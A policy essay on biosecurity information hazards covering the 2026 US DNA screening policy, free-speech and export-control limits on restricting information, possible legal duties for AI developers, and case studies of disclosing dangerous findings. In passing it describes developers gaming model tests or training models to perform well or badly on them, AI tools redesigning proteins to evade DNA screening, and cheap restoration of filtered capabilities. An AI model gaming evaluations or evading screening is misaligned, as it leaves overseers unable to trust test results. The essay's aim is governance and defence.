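On 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules that will be fully in force in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, suppliers will have to screen orders through a system that NIST has verified, check who their customers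 are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that laboratories buy to make their own DNA will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The duties fall on suppliers and their federally funded customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties do not necessarily apply to developers of AI models or biological design tools. This makes sense for a check on materials because a supplier can inspect an order without knowing which papers or models the customer used. It also means the policy gives an AI developer no reason to change its training data.

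Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, as under the July research policy. The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a later administration could revise the policy. It wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Major American DNA companies support covering the whole market because careful firms now compete with firms that skip screening.

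Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could also spread abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That depends on the American market being valuable enough to suppliers to justify complying, and on the rules covering enough of that market.

Screening DNA orders can still miss dangers that arise only when pieces are combined. A screener that looks at one order, like an editor who looks at one paper, doesn't see the other pieces. Central reporting helps only with orders that somebody has already flagged. Screening depends on recognising dangerous sequences, and NIST has warned that current tools might not detect some that AI designs. It also can't catch threats that don't require anyone to order DNA.

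The policy also creates an information hazard. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, which buyers need. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. If nearly every supplier were on the list, as a law covering the whole market would require, publishing it would reveal much less.

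### What the law protects

American law makes it much easier to control DNA than information. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The *Progressive* injunction was a rare exception, and no appeals court ruled on it.

Punishing someone after publication is also difficult if the information is true and the publisher obtained it lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed the name of a rape victim, which the police had mistakenly left in a report for the press. The Supreme Court held that a state could punish such publication only through a narrowly drawn rule that serves an interest "of the highest order". Preventing a pandemic would surely qualify. It would be harder to show that punishing one publisher prevents anything when the material is available elsewhere, as most of it will be with an aggregate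 hazard.

Restricting the sale or sharing of a dataset may face similar objections. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, treating the creation and sharing of information as speech. A rule about what a company may train its own model on is less like a limit on ordinary publishing, but a developer might still argue that it chooses training text much as an editor chooses articles for an encyclopedia. It is hard to say how a court would rule.

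Disclosure duties are safer but can still violate free speech rights. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably done so by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that made AI developers publish their opinions on which research is dangerous could meet the same objection, and it would also draw attention to that research. Requiring a confidential, factual report to a regulator would be easier to defend.

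Federal policy gives scientific research extra protection. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, forbids agencies to restrict unclassified fundamental research that the government has funded "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The directive created the choice between open research and classification, which left the H5N1 reviewers without a middle category.

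That exception gives Congress more freedom than agencies have. A law creating the Pathogen Data Board could restrict unclassified data without conflicting with the directive. The Board's supporters suggest that NIH start with its own grantees if Congress is slow. Researchers could then object that NIH was doing what the directive forbids. The president could change the directive, but many universities regard it as a basic protection for open research.

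Export controls have similar gaps, by design. The main US regulations do not apply to information that is already published, or to fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish, so they do not cover most web pages and papers in a training collection. It is less clear whether they apply when a company privately gathers published items, corrects them and adds notes on their reliability. Quist's distinction seems useful here, since the original items remain public but the corrections and notes may not be.

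Publishing a model's weights can also exempt it from export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Under such an exemption, a developer can avoid the controls by making the model available to everyone, which is the opposite of what a biosecurity official would want.

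The practical case for recalling information that is already public is also weak. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) points out that anyone can copy data without degrading them and that nobody can track all the copies. Under Executive Order 13526, even a government agency that wants to reclassify information it has properly released must show, among other things, that it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

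Agencies have still tried to withdraw records that were already public. In 2006 the office that supervises classification found that they had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives. It judged about a quarter of the withdrawals it sampled clearly inappropriate. Historians had already copied some of the documents, and the press reported the withdrawals.

A law can leave a published paper available to everyone and still require AI developers to keep it out of a model's training data, or to test what the model can do with it. This burdens readers less than withdrawing the paper would, and it is probably where legislators have the most room to act.

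### Three possible duties

Legislators could require developers to exclude listed data, to test the finished model, or to assess and document the training data as a whole.

| Duty | How to audit it | How a developer could evade it | How it becomes too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude listed data | Search the training data for listed items | Train on reworded versions or another model's answers | The list grows from particular datasets to whole subjects |
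| Test the finished model | Have independent testers repeat the tests | Submit a weaker version or choose easy tests | Ordinary competence in biology counts as dangerous |
| Assess the data as a whole | Compare the records with the data and computing used | Leave a small collection out of the records | Every developer has to analyse countless combinations |

Hausenloy and colleagues favour excluding harmful data and would make automated filtering mandatory. They also suggest that people who produce dangerous data embed unique markers in it, so that a model's answers might reveal whether its developer had used the data without permission. O'Brien's team showed that filtering can be useful for open models, but that finding does not amount to support for a legal duty to filter.

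An auditor could catch a developer that ignored such a duty completely. In the invented collection of 100 million documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten hazardous documents if the developer had not filtered. After the high-threshold filter, it would contain 0.5 on average, and after the low-threshold filter about 0.1. The auditor could therefore tell filtering from no filtering, but would need a far larger sample to tell the two filters apart. The auditor also could not detect an aggregate hazard this way, because none of the documents that combine to create it would look hazardous alone.

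Officials would have to keep an exclusion list of keystones secret, so developers would have to obey rules they could not show anyone. A list of restricted datasets would reveal much less. If the Pathogen Data Board existed, it could tell developers not to train on data from its upper levels outside an approved environment, without explaining what each dataset might contribute to. This duty would be narrow and cover little of what is already public, but it would be clear enough to enforce.

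Most developers and governments prefer testing. Anthropic's proposal would require it, and the EU and the states rely on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order on government testing, according to Fortune (2026). Companies have an interest in a rule that does not restrict what data they train on. Testing also has an advantage for aggregate hazards, because a test can cover everything the model has learned.

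The test has to include the right combination of pieces, so the law should require developers to give the model search tools and relevant documents. Otherwise a developer could pass by testing only what the model remembers. The law should also require developers to test the version the public will get before they publish the weights. A developer whose model fails will already have spent the whole training budget, so changing the data would mean paying to retrain. Both the developer and the regulator will be under pressure to accept an extra safeguard instead.

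Outsiders also need some way to judge the testers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to publish the framework behind the June order, which the government was keeping confidential. The request was reasonable, because the rules for choosing tests, who decides, and what happens after a failure are much less sensitive than the test questions. Testers have reason to keep those secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on them.

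A duty to assess the whole collection has fewer supporters, and no one has written it into law. Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to proposing one. Above some threshold, they would require developers and data sellers to disclose their training data to an outside evaluator. The Belfer Center's report also recommended that developers be more open about biological data. Both proposals would let someone see the whole collection, but neither explains how that person would find a dangerous combination.

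Like a standing reviewer of research, the evaluator would have to start from the harm. The developer would take a short list of harmful capabilities from the regulator, note which broad fields each one draws on, and record how well its data cover those fields and what it removed. If the coverage for a capability was nearly complete, the developer would have to test the model for it. The assessment would only have to help the testers decide where to look, not prove that the data are dangerous. The regulator and developer would keep it confidential because it would show which gaps in coverage remain.

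Auditors could check these records partly by arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. If a model has 100 billion parameters and its training took 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, it processed about 10 trillion tokens. If the developer accounts for only 8 trillion, about a fifth of the data is missing from the records, and the auditor can ask about it.

This would not catch a small omission. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to train hazardous knowledge back into a filtered model. That is 0.003% of 10 trillion tokens, and the rule of thumb is far less precise than that. Hausenloy and colleagues note that data are also easier to hide than computing power, because they fit on hard drives while large-scale training needs a data centre. Auditors would need logs of the training run, and staff who report omissions would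 need protection. Synthetic data add to the problem because a developer can generate them privately with an unregulated model.

Testing is the best candidate for the main duty because it is the only one of the three that examines what the combined data have produced. Assessing the data first would improve the tests, and could start as a requirement for the few companies that already have large compliance teams. A duty to exclude data is worth adding for restricted datasets that someone has already catalogued. But a general duty to exclude anything that might contribute to harm would probably lead cautious companies to remove whole areas of biology, and would still miss the general techniques that complete many dangerous combinations.

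All three duties would need a better rule on whom they cover. Current laws set thresholds by computing power and revenue, which exempt universities and small companies. Those thresholds are sensible for general-purpose models, but a biological model can be hazardous while far below them. A threshold based on the kind of training data would fit such models better. Anyone who trained a model on data in the upper Biosecurity Data Levels would then have duties, whatever the model's size.

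The rule would also have to cover people who alter a model after its release. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Maiwald's team needed less than $80 to restore most of what filtering had removed from their largest protein model. A legal duty can't stop a person who does this in secret, but it could cover companies and laboratories that publish restored models.

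## Reporting a hazard without spreading it

Several of the checks proposed so far would produce documents that are themselves dangerous. A reader could learn what to look for from a list of hazardous combinations, a filter's list of banned terms or a detailed assessment of training data.

For example, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, provides a form with 26 questions for scientists whose work might produce hazardous information. They include what the information is, what harm it could do and who could exploit it. Honest answers would form a short guide to the hazard. The framework also suggests that institutions keep a log of the projects they assess, which would collect these guides in one place.

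Publishing a list of dangerous material saves an attacker the work of gathering it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, another team spent more than $200,000 making a set of documents and tests about harmless stand-ins for biological threats. A collection of dangerous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble, so publishing one would save an attacker at least as much.

But if these documents stay secret, outsiders can't check them. An assessor may exaggerate a danger, as seems to have happened with the 2013 botulinum toxin, or may miss one. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions publish anonymised case summaries and statistics. Those would show how often an institution restricts its findings, but not whether the restrictions were justified. An auditor could learn more by secretly adding invented projects with known answers to those under review, and could publish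 the reviewers' error rate without revealing anything about the real projects.

### Four disclosures compared

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) warns that AI software for finding medicines could also design chemical weapons. The researchers had tried this for a conference on the misuse of technology. The software proposed a known nerve agent and related compounds, but the researchers did not make or test any of them.

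In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They and their colleagues published the work in *Science* in October 2025, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes.

The other two cases come from AI developers and researchers. O'Brien's team had to decide what to release from its experiments on filtered training data. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

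| Case | Published | Withheld | Who got the rest | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | The finding and a general account | The designed molecules and many details | Nobody got the molecules | Press alarm, and emails asking for the molecules |
| Wittmann and colleagues | The findings and much of the data | The redesigned sequences, the screening result for each, and the code | Applicants whom a non-profit approves | Screening companies had a fix before publication |
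| O'Brien and colleagues | The paper, code and models | The dataset of filtered training data | The team kept it | Outsiders can test the models without the dataset |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | That the weaknesses exist, and which standards they do not affect | The affected algorithms, the methods and the exact dates | The US government | Confusion over how serious the threat was |

Urbina's team used data and software that anyone could get. Sean Ekins, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the journal and its reviewers still asked the team to remove many of the details. Those cuts probably made little difference to an expert who already had the same tools. Withholding the molecules made more sense, because they were a finished product that would have saved even an expert some work.

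O'Brien and colleagues described their decision as "an abundance of caution", since they had worked only with existing material on stand-ins for real threats. The decision did little harm to science, because others can check their main claim with the published models.

### When a fix can end the secrecy

Software researchers have a fairly settled way to report a flaw. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the finder then publishes. A deadline stops the maker from stalling. The US cybersecurity agency, for instance, may disclose a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even if no fix is ready.

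Millett (2024) doubts that this 45-day countdown suits biology in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*. A vaccine or treatment may take years or never arrive, and people can't switch bodies as they might switch operating systems. If nobody can produce a fix before the deadline, publishing after it helps attackers and puts no useful pressure on anyone.

The screening problem could be handled the way software flaws are because the weakness was in software. Wittmann told Microsoft Research in an interview that the major screening systems had a fix for the first example within a week or two. Broader testing and better fixes took months. The team then told the rest of the industry through a consortium with more than 40 members in ten countries. This is far easier than reaching every computer owner. But a fix protects only the companies that use it, and Microsoft's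 *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) acknowledged that most DNA screening was still voluntary and uneven.

Cryptography is an intermediate case. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can remove them by correcting a line of code. However, newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers can serve as replacements, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect these. They have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy can protect people during the switch, but it can't protect messages that someone has already copied.

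A hazard that arises from combining published papers is harder to report and fix than a software flaw, because it has no maker to contact and the published information can't be recalled. Defenders can sometimes strengthen a later barrier, such as DNA screening, and the finder can then report the hazard to the people who run it.

### Whom to tell first

The obvious people to tell about a hazard are those who can reduce it. Microsoft's team asked two large DNA companies for permission to test their screening software. It also shared an early paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and waited until July 2024 to tell the wider industry. Millett explains that permission mattered because a company can't tell a researcher from an attacker when it notices someone trying to get dangerous sequences past its software. Millett adds that laws against weapons of mass destruction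 may treat a well-meaning tester much more harshly than computer-misuse laws do.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. That seems reasonable for a weakness that affects so many systems, because officials set the standards and can urge everyone to switch. But a finder should decide what to share before contacting the government. One of Atanda and colleagues' expert advisers warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if the finder shares it only with people who need to know.

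A finder should also consult others before going public, because other people may have found the same thing. Suppose ten people independently discover a hazard, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person decides for everyone. A trusted place to report such findings would let people learn that others had already considered whether to publish. Millett wants one for DNA screening but admits that it is much easier to say what a finder should not do than to agree on what they should do.

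### What an outsider needs to check the claim

In cryptography, someone can sometimes prove that they have made a discovery without explaining it. A person who has broken a digital signature scheme can forge a signature on any message a sceptic chooses, which shows that the attack works without revealing how. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to check. A discovery that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check, because there may be nothing to demonstrate. Software can check a proof of the speedup, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

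Anthropic and OpenAI's December statement included no demonstration or proof and did not name an algorithm to test. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The companies did not say whether the flaws affected the kind of mathematics Bitcoin depends on, and Bitcoin's price rose about 3% and then fell back on the day of their statement. A few independent cryptographers could have checked the claim under confidentiality and published a joint verdict on its severity. The public would then have known much more about the threat without learning the methods.

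Anthropic had been far more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in some detail because neither affected any system then in use. The two decisions are consistent with the sensible rule of publishing a method when nobody depends on what it breaks.

Biology rarely allows such a clean demonstration. The most convincing way to show that a design is dangerous is to make it, which creates the danger and may be a crime. Millett advises finders to take as few steps towards a real biological hazard as they can. Microsoft's team had an unusual advantage, because the DNA companies could confirm the weakness by running the sequences through their own software, without anyone making a protein. But some uncertainty remained, because the team could only predict by computer which of the redesigned proteins would still work. Urbina's team was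 also left uncertain. Its software had proposed a known weapon, which suggested that the other designs might be dangerous too, but the researchers had not looked into whether anyone could make some of them.

Scientific reviewers also need enough detail to check a paper. When Wittmann and his colleagues submitted theirs without the sensitive parts, the reviewers asked them to restore some. Experts had already given them contradictory advice, with some wanting full openness and others as little detail as possible. They eventually published considerably more than they had in a December 2024 draft. To decide what to add, they asked how much each item would help someone who already had the public tools. This uplift test, applied to a single paper, let them release material that a general rule against "sensitive data" would have withheld.

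### Who keeps the rest

The rest went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Millett works. Its staff sort requests into three tiers of hazard. Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants get the reasons and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

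This is roughly what the H5N1 reviewers had wanted and could not find in time. It also improves on asking authors to answer requests themselves, since authors change jobs and may be reluctant to help a critic. But IBBIS is not completely independent, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, was one of the paper's authors. A committee with no ties to the paper would be better placed to judge a request from someone hoping to show the paper was wrong.

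The arrangement may also become riskier as more researchers use it. Alexanian told Microsoft Research that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers. If one organisation held the withheld parts of fifty papers, its archive would bring together material that fifty teams had judged too dangerous to publish. Thieves would have one target instead of fifty, and an approved user could combine files that different committees had released for different reasons. Splitting the archive would reduce the risk from theft but increase the risk of such combinations, because no single holder would see everything a person had requested. It might be better to store the files separately and keep a shared record of who has received what. Carter and Butchello see such oversight of use as one of the main benefits of managed access.

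Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their cryptographic findings under their own control, with restricted access and tighter security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies may well be good at guarding secrets, but they also found the weaknesses, sell the kind of technology that found them, and help decide what the public hears, so users have to trust them a great deal.

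### When to reconsider

A restriction needs a date or an event that forces a review. For software, that event is usually the release of a fix. The IBBIS scheme provides for releasing material once the risk subsides, though someone still has to judge when that has happened. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the natural time would be when most important systems have switched to the new standards. The December statement includes no date for publishing the methods and no commitment to publish them at all.

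Some biological hazards will never have such a moment. A fixed review date is still useful because the holder must justify secrecy again, rather than keep it because nobody remembers to ask. The review can also lead to tighter controls. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous over time, for example when a technique needed to exploit it gets much cheaper.

Atanda and colleagues build reviews into the research. Scientists assess the hazard when they propose a project, again within eight weeks of starting (or by the midpoint, if that is sooner), and once more before publication. The first form takes under half an hour and the second about an hour, so the burden is small. Their scoring system is weaker because it places each project in a grid by likelihood and severity instead of multiplying precise values. The lowest band of likelihood can include both a 1%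 chance and a 0.01% chance, although for the same harm the first is a hundred times worse in expectation. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend more careful calculation for unlikely catastrophes, which matter most here.

Defences also need reviewing. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies involved, wanted someone to repeat the screening tests every six months, because the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out. The team had written its first paper within a month, but then spent a year and a half to two years working out what it could responsibly publish.

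### Publicity and silence

Good historical evidence shows that warnings can give people ideas. Lewis and colleagues describe how the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons led Japan to believe that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and so encouraged Japan's own programme. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Urbina's team had a milder version of this problem when strangers wrote to ask for the molecules. The team had also lost control of when its paper appeared, because the journal published it early by mistake, and learned of the publication from blogs.

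Withholding a hazardous result can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a virus they had modified to control mice could kill vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the result should never have been published, since the virus is related to smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change without realising what could happen. There were also stories of researchers who had quietly thrown out virus stocks after an alarming result. They may have acted responsibly, but nobody else learned from their results. Some experts credit the Australian paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough.

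How to weigh these considerations depends partly on who is likely to misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only serious threats are a few highly capable groups, sharing something easy to discover is fairly safe, because those groups probably know it already. But if the threats include many less capable people, most of them might never come up with even an easy insight on their own.

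How to report a hazard also depends on how many defenders need to know. A few dozen DNA companies can get a private warning, so Wittmann's team could wait for the fix before telling the public. The cryptographic weaknesses required some public announcement because nobody can privately warn everyone who uses the internet. The US government sensibly told people what to switch to without saying what was wrong.

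Biologists could sometimes do the same, for instance by recommending better screening or broader vaccine research without describing the combination of findings that worried them. But people would then have to act on a warning they can't examine. They may do so once or twice, particularly if independent experts have seen the evidence, but they will eventually stop listening to an agency that keeps asking for expensive precautions and never explains any of them.
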